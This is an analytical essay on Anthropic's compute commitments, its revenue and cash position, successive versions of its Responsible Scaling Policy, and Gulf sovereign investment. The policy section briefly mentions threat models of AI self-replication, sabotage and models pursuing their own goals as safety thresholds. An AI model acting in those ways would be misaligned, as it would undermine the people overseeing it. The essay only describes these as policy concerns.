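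Anthropic's own figure supersedes all of these. In the November amendment it disclosed commitments of about $895.4 billion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. It expects to incur about $447.5 billion of this before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, and the rest by 2045. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains that the total omits the later TPUs and the AMD chips because those deals have no fixed dollar amount. With them, planned spending exceeds $1 trillion. The other contracts in the table total about $640 billion, so roughly $250 billion must come from agreements that the press has not itemised, probably including data centre leases.

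### Revenue and the forecasts it overtook

Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and about $4.6 billion in 2025. It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). These figures may somewhat overstate the company's revenue. Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable* points out that Anthropic has historically counted the full price of sales made through cloud partners as revenue, although the partners keep a share.

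Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than it forecast. In October 2025 the company was aiming for a run rate (recent sales projected over a full year) of $20 billion by the end of 2026, or $26 billion in the best case, according to the Reuters report in Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic στοχεύει σχεδόν να τριπλασιάσει τα ετήσια έσοδά της το 2026* (2025). By May 2026 its run rate had reached $47 billion. A November 2025 projection put 2028 revenue at up to $70 billion, with positive cash flow possible in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Banks on Increased AI Demand for 28% Growth Jump*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that cash flow turned positive in the first half of 2026 and that the 2028 target is now $190–200 billion.

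These errors help to explain the contracts. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it bought much of its 2026 supply based on 2025 forecasts that were too low. Demand exceeded supply, and in the third quarter the company had to take on $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. A company that has just paid higher prices because it ordered too little will tend to order more, whatever it thinks about racing.

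Third-quarter results also gave the first sign that growth might disappoint. Revenue rose 45% from the second quarter, when it had risen more than 140%. Several backers had hoped for annualised revenue above $100 billion by the end of the year, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*. Third-quarter revenue annualises to about $68 billion. A person who attended the company's October investor meeting said Anthropic still expected $110 billion.

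### From fixed costs to release dates

InterCapital describes Anthropic's income statement as a race between "pay-per-token revenue growth and a contractually fixed compute bill". It draws no conclusion about safety, but its description helps explain the critics' worry. Usage-based sales made up about 80% of first-half revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). Customers who pay by use can leave within days, but Anthropic owes minimum compute payments for years. If it holds back a finished model for three months of extra testing, it still has to make those payments, and customers who wanted a better model may find one at OpenAI.

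Anthropic expects its SpaceXAI contract to reach full capacity in December 2026. The contract will then cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37.2 billion a year, which is more than the company's annualized first-half revenue of $32.6 billion.

However, this comparison sets a future cost against past revenue. At the third-quarter revenue rate, the contract would take about 55% of revenue. The new chips should also bring in sales. Anthropic told investors that it earned $1.70 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute that quarter, and at that ratio $37.2 billion of compute would bring in about $63 billion. If those sales didn't come, Anthropic could leave the contract after the initial periods by giving 90 days' notice, during which it would pay roughly $9.3 billion.

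Fixed contracts also raise the cost of a delay only modestly. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of first-half revenue after the cost of serving customers. If it paid for that computing only when customers used it, it would still lose about 85 cents for each dollar of lost sales. Its high margins would therefore give it a strong reason to release early even without fixed contracts.

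The contracts add the risk that Anthropic runs out of money. On a podcast in early 2026, Amodei said that if he misjudged the growth rate by a year, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). He was explaining why it is hard to decide how much capacity to buy. Anthropic has bought much more capacity since then.

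Some of Anthropic's financing penalises slow growth. Anthropic can cover certain Broadcom lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) reports that if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% and the holder can convert at 85% of the market price. The higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full amount. Anthropic could afford that, but its shareholders would also lose from the discounted conversion. Google has tied a further $20 billion of investment to performance targets. These terms are better evidence of pressure than the headline totals because they give falling short a financial cost. They don't cover release dates, but delaying a model could cause Anthropic to miss a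 revenue target.

The third quarter is a partial test of whether revenue depends on having the best model. Thezvi attributes the slowdown to users disliking several Claude models and to OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra, and he expected growth to recover with Claude Opus 5.5. If he is right, falling behind slows revenue growth within months. But in the same quarter, Meta and Microsoft, both large customers, made more use of their own tools, and Anthropic and OpenAI cut prices. Anthropic also cut back sales to developers who were using Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice that it said had supplied 5–7% of its revenue. These changes make it hard to say how much of the slowdown came from the models themselves.

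### How long Anthropic could afford to wait

Judging by its accounts, Anthropic was under no immediate financial pressure to hurry. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. By June it had used up only about $9.4 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding, according to a figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by thezvi. Operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half, although the company attributed part of this to the timing of payments.

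Anthropic's operating profit, which is revenue minus the cost of running the business, was close to zero. The company made $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. The loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme, without which the company would have made about $1.4 billion. The net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half is much less informative. Most of it arose because investors' convertible notes rose in value along with the company, and accounting rules treat that rise as a loss.

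By a rough calculation, Anthropic could go a year without releasing anything better and still have more than $100 billion, before counting any money from the share offering. This assumes its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year. It would owe about $70 billion under its commitments, and other costs were running at roughly $22 billion a year, leaving out the donation charge, so it would lose about $24 billion.

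The position looks much worse from October 2027 to the end of 2030, when the commitments average about $116 billion a year. If revenue were still flat, the remaining cash would last about a year and a half. Revenue might well fall if rivals moved ahead, which would shorten that time. Anthropic could make the cash last longer by cancelling the SpaceXAI contract, raising more money or renegotiating with Amazon and Google, which own stakes in the company and would presumably rather be paid late than see it go bankrupt.

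Anthropic could therefore afford to delay a model by several months, and a claim in 2026 that its bills forced it to release one sooner would be hard to believe. But it could not afford to go several years without growing. If every company slowed down together, as Amodei wants, Anthropic would not lose customers to faster rivals, but it would still have to pay for capacity it had bought expecting rapid growth.

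### Training and serving on the same chips

The calculation also fails to distinguish postponing a release from postponing the training of a new model. Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so chips that are not training a model can serve customers. As long as demand exceeds supply, as the company says it consistently has, a training pause leaves little capacity idle and may even save money. In the third quarter, a pause could have reduced the need for expensive short-term capacity. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November, with most of these contracts already signed, Anthropic put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Such a pause costs the company later, because the better model arrives late.

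Sharing also limits what can be inferred from the contracts about intent. Anthropic told investors that the use of advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute". A company expecting that would sign large contracts whether it meant only to sell its existing models or to reach self-improving AI before anyone else. The contracts show how much demand Anthropic expects, and they give it a reason to keep revenue growing.

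Anthropic's use of its existing capacity is more telling. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Training, research and internal use took at least 66%, up from about half. Anthropic was turning customers away for lack of capacity during this period, so it was giving up some sales to build and study models. That fits poorly with the idea that it buys chips mainly to meet demand. It doesn't prove that Anthropic is in a race either, because the research share presumably includes safety work and employees' everyday use of Claude, and the company doesn't disclose the breakdown.

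Anthropic never promised to limit how much computing it buys, but its compute contracts are in tension with Amodei's assurance that the company will take as long as it needs to be confident in a model. Anthropic had enough cash to keep that assurance when he gave it. By 2028, its ability to do so will depend on revenue it has yet to earn.

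## How the Responsible Scaling Policy changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances to support a pause in training if one proved necessary. This supported a larger promise, the pause commitment, under which Anthropic would halt whenever its safeguards were not adequate for its models. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026. The promise about finances is also missing from the July 2026 version, and Anthropic did not mention removing it in the policy's changelog or in its announcement of the February rewrite.

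### The policy in 2023

Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic based the policy's structure on biosafety levels, the US government's standards for handling dangerous biological materials. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards a model at that level would need.

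A chess program, for example, was ASL-1 and needed no safeguards. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but did not yet add much to the risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it completed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

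Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic needed security strong enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and even states could not steal them cheaply. This was required before training because a stolen model is dangerous even if its developer never releases it. Anthropic could release the model only if leading experts had spent dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying to get help from it that could lead to a catastrophe, and had failed.

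Anthropic committed to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, whenever its progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" that the models' safety level required. To notice this in time, it would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and also every three months. It aimed to set the warning threshold at about a sixth of the effective compute at which models would become dangerous, so that a model that had grown fourfold since its last test would still fall short of that point.

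If tests raised an alarm before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume if it showed that the alarm was false and wrote better tests. Otherwise it had to wait until the next level's security was in place. If the model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would restrict access to the weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

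The 2023 policy gave Anthropic almost no room to loosen its restrictions because rivals were less careful. Anthropic could imagine "a substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and it would then consult governments and explain itself publicly. A footnote also ruled out measuring its models against other companies' dangerous ones, because their danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose the same risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, described the company's protocols as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part.

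Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. When it launched the policy, Anthropic warned that "rapid iteration and course correction will almost certainly be necessary", but it expected most changes to be incremental, such as a new level or a better set of tests.

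### Version 2.0 and the clause about rivals

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens by describing a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable, and Anthropic repeated the sentence in both versions of 2025. But it made many of the rules looser, and listed most of these changes openly:

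- It now tested models every six months instead of every three.
- It gave up the sixfold buffer, because nobody could measure one reliably.
- It replaced fixed tests with a written argument that a model was far enough from danger.
- A model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself would now prompt further study, where before it would have triggered the ASL-3 safeguards.

It also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards.

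At the same time, Anthropic admitted that it had not fully followed version 1.0. Its page of policy updates still lists the lapses (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, and this omission can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible. But it then relaxed two of the rules it had not followed, the testing interval and the buffer. Its reasons were sensible, since rushing can make tests worse, but a company can find sensible reasons to relax almost any rule it has just broken.

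In the most important change, made in a footnote, Anthropic widened its emergency exception to cover ordinary competitors, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research group GovAI. If another developer without equivalent safeguards had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, Anthropic might now lower its own safeguards. It would also press the US government to act.

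From then on, all of Anthropic's safeguards depended in principle on what its rivals did. Yet Anthropic left the new clause out of its list of the version's most notable changes and did not hint at it in the opening sentence about a public commitment.

### Two changes in the spring of 2025

In version 2.1 (31 March 2025), Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and split its AI research threshold in two. It also dropped its promise to define each safety level before training models at the level below. Instead, it said it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, so defining a whole level in advance added complexity for little benefit.

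Anthropic stated plainly in the policy document's changelog that the new commitment replaced an old one. Its public updates page, however, called version 2.1 a set of "minor updates" and described the new commitment without mentioning the replacement. The press seems to have missed the change. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* covers the new thresholds but not the dropped commitment.

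Less than two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, after its evaluators found that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had still not defined ASL-4, which it had promised to do in 2023. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and Anthropic later added that its current policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise also covered the tests for detecting when a model was approaching those thresholds, which Anthropic had not published.

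Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before continuing to train a model past the ASL-3 alarm, but it withdrew that promise on 31 March. If Opus 4 passed the alarm in training before then, Anthropic broke the promise; otherwise, it withdrew the promise just in time. The date Opus 4 passed the alarm is not public. Anthropic could also say that it never established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards and applied them as a precaution.

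Anthropic published version 2.2 on 14 May 2025, about a week before the release of Opus 4. It changed a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic announced the change publicly, on its updates page as well as in the changelog.

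Anthropic also said it narrowed the standard because the biological danger it had in mind came from many people using an unguarded model, and they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. The argument is reasonable for that danger, but the timing was poor, because Anthropic narrowed the standard just before first having to meet it. The company may have feared failing the wider version, but no public evidence shows whether it would have.

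### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy and published a long explanation, which began with the old policy's successes. Anthropic (2026) said that the need to meet the ASL-3 standard had pushed its staff to build better filters against biological misuse, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since. This is better evidence for a race to the top than Amodei's story about recruits, because it identifies both the practice and the companies that copied it.

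Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a threshold would give it clear evidence to show governments and rivals. Instead, its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards needed for more capable models. Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND said that security able to withstand the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

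Anthropic divided the policy in two. One part sets out what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do. The other recommends what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally.

For AI that could automate AI research, there is a large difference between what Anthropic recommends to developers and what it plans to do itself. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of such systems make a strong argument that nobody could use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security against the strongest states, and controls that stop even the chief executive from misusing a model. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, regular checks of Claude's behaviour,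 and better internal attacks on its safeguards. These plans are useful, but Anthropic could complete all of them and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

Williams and Freund stress, accurately, that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, a point some of the angrier reactions overlooked. Anthropic gave up promises about future models, which had so far placed little burden on it. One of these promises was close to taking effect. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The same day, keeping a promise it made when it launched Opus 4.5, it published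 a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, which covers some of what the required case would have covered. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold and the requirement.

Williams and Freund also found that nuclear and radiological risks, and all references to cyber operations, had disappeared from the policy without explanation.

### When Anthropic must still delay

The Responsible Scaling Policy still requires Anthropic to delay a model in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. In the July version, these are models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. A model that could help design new biological weapons would not qualify for that reason alone.

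In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but it may stop waiting once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

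Neither covers a close race with a careless rival, the situation Anthropic says it fears. The company remains free to pause anyway and says it would "strongly consider" doing so. In November 2026 it postponed training a model, as Mathur reported, apparently without any clause requiring it to.

Anthropic has replaced the pause commitment with more openness. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models, including the riskiest ones that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks their benefits justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. But Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer only if a report covers a highly capable model and is heavily redacted, or if the Trust asks for a review. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic is therefore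 still largely "grading its own homework". The understatement that METR found in the August 2026 report supports their complaint and shows that outside reviewers can be useful.

### The later versions and the roadmap

Anthropic announced each of the next four versions. Version 3.1 (2 April 2026) clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that the company was free to pause. Version 3.2 (29 April) gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 (26 May) revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 (8 July) required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a Risk Report, which it had already done in its previous report. But it also let the company show the unredacted reports to as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance.

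The delay rules depend on the definition of the research threshold, which Anthropic changed twice in these five months. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic then explained that it meant the progress of AI as a whole, not the productivity of researchers, which is easier to double. For example, if developers normally make ninefold progress a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better methods, then doubling the pace would mean 81-fold progress in a year.

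In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if other factors slow research down by as much as AI speeds it up. It also measures the doubling against the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI. This addresses METR's concern about an unusually slow baseline, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach, and it came shortly before METR estimated that Anthropic was moving at around twice its earlier pace.

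The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but not binding. Anthropic promises to report on whether it meets them and to try not to weaken a goal merely because it is failing to meet it. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company met its goal of becoming better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses in October, nearly three months early. It has changed other goals. In July, Anthropic (2026) reworded its goal of updating the public version of Claude's constitution, the document that describes the model's intended values. It now has 90 days from when it deploys a model trained on a new version, rather than from when it changes the document internally. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it gives the company more time.

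On 19 October 2026 Anthropic added a goal on the pace of AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company wrote that policies to stop the release of dangerous models may also need to address how quickly research proceeds. Anthropic gave itself until 15 January 2027 to publish a framework on this or explain why it has not. The goal is easy to meet because an explanation is enough, and a framework for policy need not bind Anthropic itself. But the old policy never addressed pace directly and let Anthropic go as fast as it liked as long as its safeguards kept up.

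### One model under the old and new rules

Suppose Anthropic is halfway through training a model when tests show that the model could do the work of the company's whole research staff. The security needed to keep a hostile state from stealing it will take nine months to build, and a competitor with weaker safeguards is three months behind.

Under the 2023 text, Anthropic stops training. After confirming that the alarm was real, it defines the next safety level and waits nine months for the security work. The competitor catches up after three months and has the more advanced model for the next six. Anthropic still cannot resume training, because the competitor is careless but is not a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. The board could still vote to change the policy, but it would have to do so openly.

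If Anthropic has a highly capable model but no clear lead, and its competitor lacks strong safeguards, neither rule applies under the July 2026 text and Anthropic may continue. It must still publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. If it justifies continuing partly by citing the competitor, the board and the Trust must approve its Risk Report.

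If the competitor were two years behind, the outcomes would be similar, because Anthropic would have to wait nine months under either text. They would also be similar for a model that only helped novices make known biological weapons, since the ASL-3 safeguards already cover that danger. The outcomes would differ mainly in a close race, which is the most likely case.

The 2024 text falls between the two but is closer to the later one. Under it, Anthropic would have started with a duty to pause, then used the footnote to lower its safeguards because a competitor was about to cross the threshold without equivalent ones. It would also have had to press the US government for regulation. The outcome for the model could easily have been the same as in 2026. In the case that matters most, Anthropic gave up most of the original promise in October 2024.

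### The dispute over whether the policy was binding

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He defends the change partly by arguing that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to interpret ambiguous results as safe, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would require very costly safeguards or even a pause. He also argues that a careful company that stops alone only lets less careful ones take the lead, and that regulation strong enough to stop everyone looks unlikely. He had always thought of the policy as a first draft that might change beyond recognition, and his earlier writing on such commitments had suggested escape clauses. But he accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

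The argument about incentives is sound, but it also applies to the new policy. Anthropic still decides whether a model is highly capable, and if it says yes, it can still face outside review and sometimes a delay. Its incentive to say no is weaker than before, mainly because the consequences of saying yes are less severe.

Oliver Habryka, a prominent figure in the AI safety community, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. When he asked them about Anthropic's supposed promise not to push the frontier, he says, they replied that any such promise had been vague, but that the RSP was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it. He exempts Karnofsky from this criticism because he found Karnofsky's position consistent. Other critics say that people made career decisions because of the pause commitment. Karnofsky replied that he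 had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

Habryka's account is one person's recollection, but his side of the dispute doesn't depend on private conversations. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and singled out the pause commitment. Anyone who concluded from this that Anthropic would pause alone had understood it correctly.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first, mostly because of the change to the pause commitment, but came to view it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and if it wouldn't have, they prefer that it say so rather than keep a promise it would not honour. They also worry that other companies will follow Anthropic's retreat without copying its Risk Reports. If rivals adopted similar policies because Anthropic had one, they may weaken theirs now that Anthropic has weakened its own,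 which would reverse the race to the top. They add that if no company can stop alone, Anthropic should have pushed harder for laws that make every company stop. Amodei has since asked for such laws, including powers for regulators to block the training of dangerous models.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change it at any time, and the company judges for itself whether it has met the policy's flexible standard of a strong argument. Readers therefore have to trust Anthropic, which he thinks has just broken promises that many people relied on. The plan may still be good, and he expects Anthropic to mostly do what it believes is right. But the 2023 policy was meant to reassure people who did not already trust Anthropic's judgement, and the new one gives them much less reassurance.

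The RSP remains voluntary, and state laws do little to make up for that. Anthropic meets the requirements of laws such as California's SB 53 through a separate compliance framework. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Thezvi, complains that this framework is weaker than the RSP and contains nothing binding about models that Anthropic uses internally.

### Which promises Anthropic broke

The clearest breaches came in 2024, when Anthropic tested late and skipped steps it had promised to take. They were minor, and the public knows about them because Anthropic disclosed them. Whether Anthropic broke its promise to define ASL-4 will remain unclear until someone learns when Opus 4 crossed the alarm threshold. Anthropic made the insider exclusion openly, by revising the policy, but the timing was suspicious.

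Anthropic also dropped the pause commitment openly. It announced the change, explained it at length and, by its own account, made it before it had faced the choice between pausing alone and going ahead. The MisAnthropic Statement is therefore wrong if it means that Anthropic weakened this pledge quietly in February 2026. "Quietly" fits October 2024 much better, when Anthropic used a footnote to make its safeguards depend on its rivals and went on describing them as a public commitment. It also partly fits the March 2025 notice and the lost promise about finances.

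Still, a promise to stop is worth something only if it holds when stopping becomes costly. A company that openly withdraws the promise as that moment approaches has broken no rule, but it leaves the people who relied on the promise about as badly off as if it had. Anthropic had also told them in 2023 to expect mostly incremental changes, and a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency. In February 2026 it loosened the policy substantially, citing ambiguous tests, slow governments and competition, all of which it could have foreseen when it made the promise.

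## Gulf state money and the stance against authoritarian power

Anthropic cited rival companies as a reason for loosening its safety policy. Amodei also cites rival governments as a reason nobody should halt AI development altogether, writing in his November 2026 essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". By then, funds controlled by the governments of Qatar and Abu Dhabi, both hereditary monarchies, had bought shares in Anthropic.

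### Why Anthropic wants democracies to lead

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei called AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" and said democracies must be able to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) quotes the passage. He wanted to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian states and to stop those states from overpowering democracies.

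He has since explained why AI could make those abuses worse. Today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. "AI-enabled autocracies would not have such limits," he wrote, in a passage Platformer quotes. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called autocracy "simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he also wants democracies to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", though never for mass surveillance of their own citizens.

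The main policy Dario Amodei supports is export controls, US rules that restrict which countries can buy advanced AI chips. In January 2025 he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued in the Wall Street Journal for tighter controls against China. That August he publicly accused Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, of an "outrageous lie". In May 2026 an Anthropic policy paper called for tougher controls, an end to covert access to data centres, and defences against developers training their models on the answers of better ones. According to Particle's *Anthropic Warns of 2028 AGI*, the company wanted to preserve a lead of 12 to 24 months.

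This advocacy is only modest evidence of principle, because export controls also hold back Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic. It did carry some risk because, as Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics*, Huang is one of two or three people who can directly affect Anthropic's supply of computing power. But Nvidia is now an investor in Anthropic, so the quarrel doesn't seem to have done lasting damage. Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies based in China is better evidence because it gives up revenue, although it also makes it harder for Chinese developers to copy Claude.

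### The July 2025 memo

Anthropic once applied a similar principle to investors. In 2024 it declined money from Saudi Arabia on national security grounds, according to a CNBC report cited in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025). In the same period, an investment firm from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) bought part of the roughly 8% stake in Anthropic held by FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. FTX's estate was selling the shares to repay its creditors, so Anthropic received none of the money. Kurko treats the purchase as a sign that Anthropic was already softening its stance, but it is weak evidence of whose investment Anthropic was willing to seek.

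The company changed course in July 2025, when Amodei told employees in a Slack message obtained by WIRED that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He wrote that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that without access to this money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". $100B was more than 250 times Anthropic's revenue in 2024.

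Anthropic's competitors were already raising money in the region. In January 2025 OpenAI announced a $500 billion data centre project with backing from a UAE-owned investment group. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Huang joined President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May, but Anthropic did not. Amodei described a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained an advantage by "getting deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East". Because the industry had no common position against this, he thought Anthropic was "now stuck with it as an individual company" and had to make up some of the disadvantage in a "less objectionable" way.

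He proposed taking the money only as "narrowly scoped", "purely financial" investment, so that investors would gain no leverage over the company. He continued to oppose large data centres in the region, which would put powerful computers within reach of an authoritarian government.

Amodei conceded that the investments would enrich "dictators". "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. But he thought it was too difficult to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success". He expected accusations of hypocrisy, which he called a "Comms Headache" and blamed on "very stupid" commentators who misunderstood the issues. He also wrote, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," according to The American Bazaar.

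Anthropic gave much the same reason in February 2026 for dropping its pause commitment. In both cases it thought everyone would be better off if all companies held back, but saw little good in holding back alone. The argument is reasonable each time, but it shows a limit of the race to the top. Refusing Gulf money was a responsible practice that Anthropic had followed at some cost, but its rivals did not adopt it, and Anthropic ended up following them instead.

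### What the funds bought

Two months after the memo, Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, as a "significant" investor in its next funding round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital the company had "previously ignored". MGX, a state-backed investor from Abu Dhabi, invested the following February.

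| Round | Amount raised from all investors | Company value after the round | Gulf investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA |
| Series G, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | QIA, MGX |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | QIA, MGX |

Zawya reports that QIA took part in all three rounds, and Institutional Investor lists MGX in Series G. The Intercept writes that Anthropic seldom acknowledges its Abu Dhabi owners in public. That is a fair comment on the May policy paper, which left them out, but Anthropic named both funds when it announced the rounds they joined. It did not hide the investments, though the public learned the reasons for them only from a leak.

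GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, has played a larger part than either Gulf fund. It led Series G with the investment firm Coatue, co-led Series H, and has reportedly invested more than $4.5 billion. Fortune (2026) lists the funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi among Anthropic's backers, but critics have focused on the Gulf funds.

The amounts QIA and MGX invested are not public, and Anthropic's prospectus does not include them. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, the company disclosed only Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, as significant shareholders. It did not individually name investors that held less than 5% and were not selling shares in the offering. That threshold is high for a company of this size, since a stake just under 5% would have been worth more than $80 billion after the first day of trading.

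The Gulf stakes are probably much smaller than that. Each of the three rounds sold only 7% or 8% of the company across all investors. MGX was one of five investors that helped GIC and Coatue lead Series G, so it may have bought a sizeable part of that round, but this would still be a small part of the company. The Intercept, Anthropic's main critic on this subject, also concludes that the UAE's stake is probably small and its influence limited.

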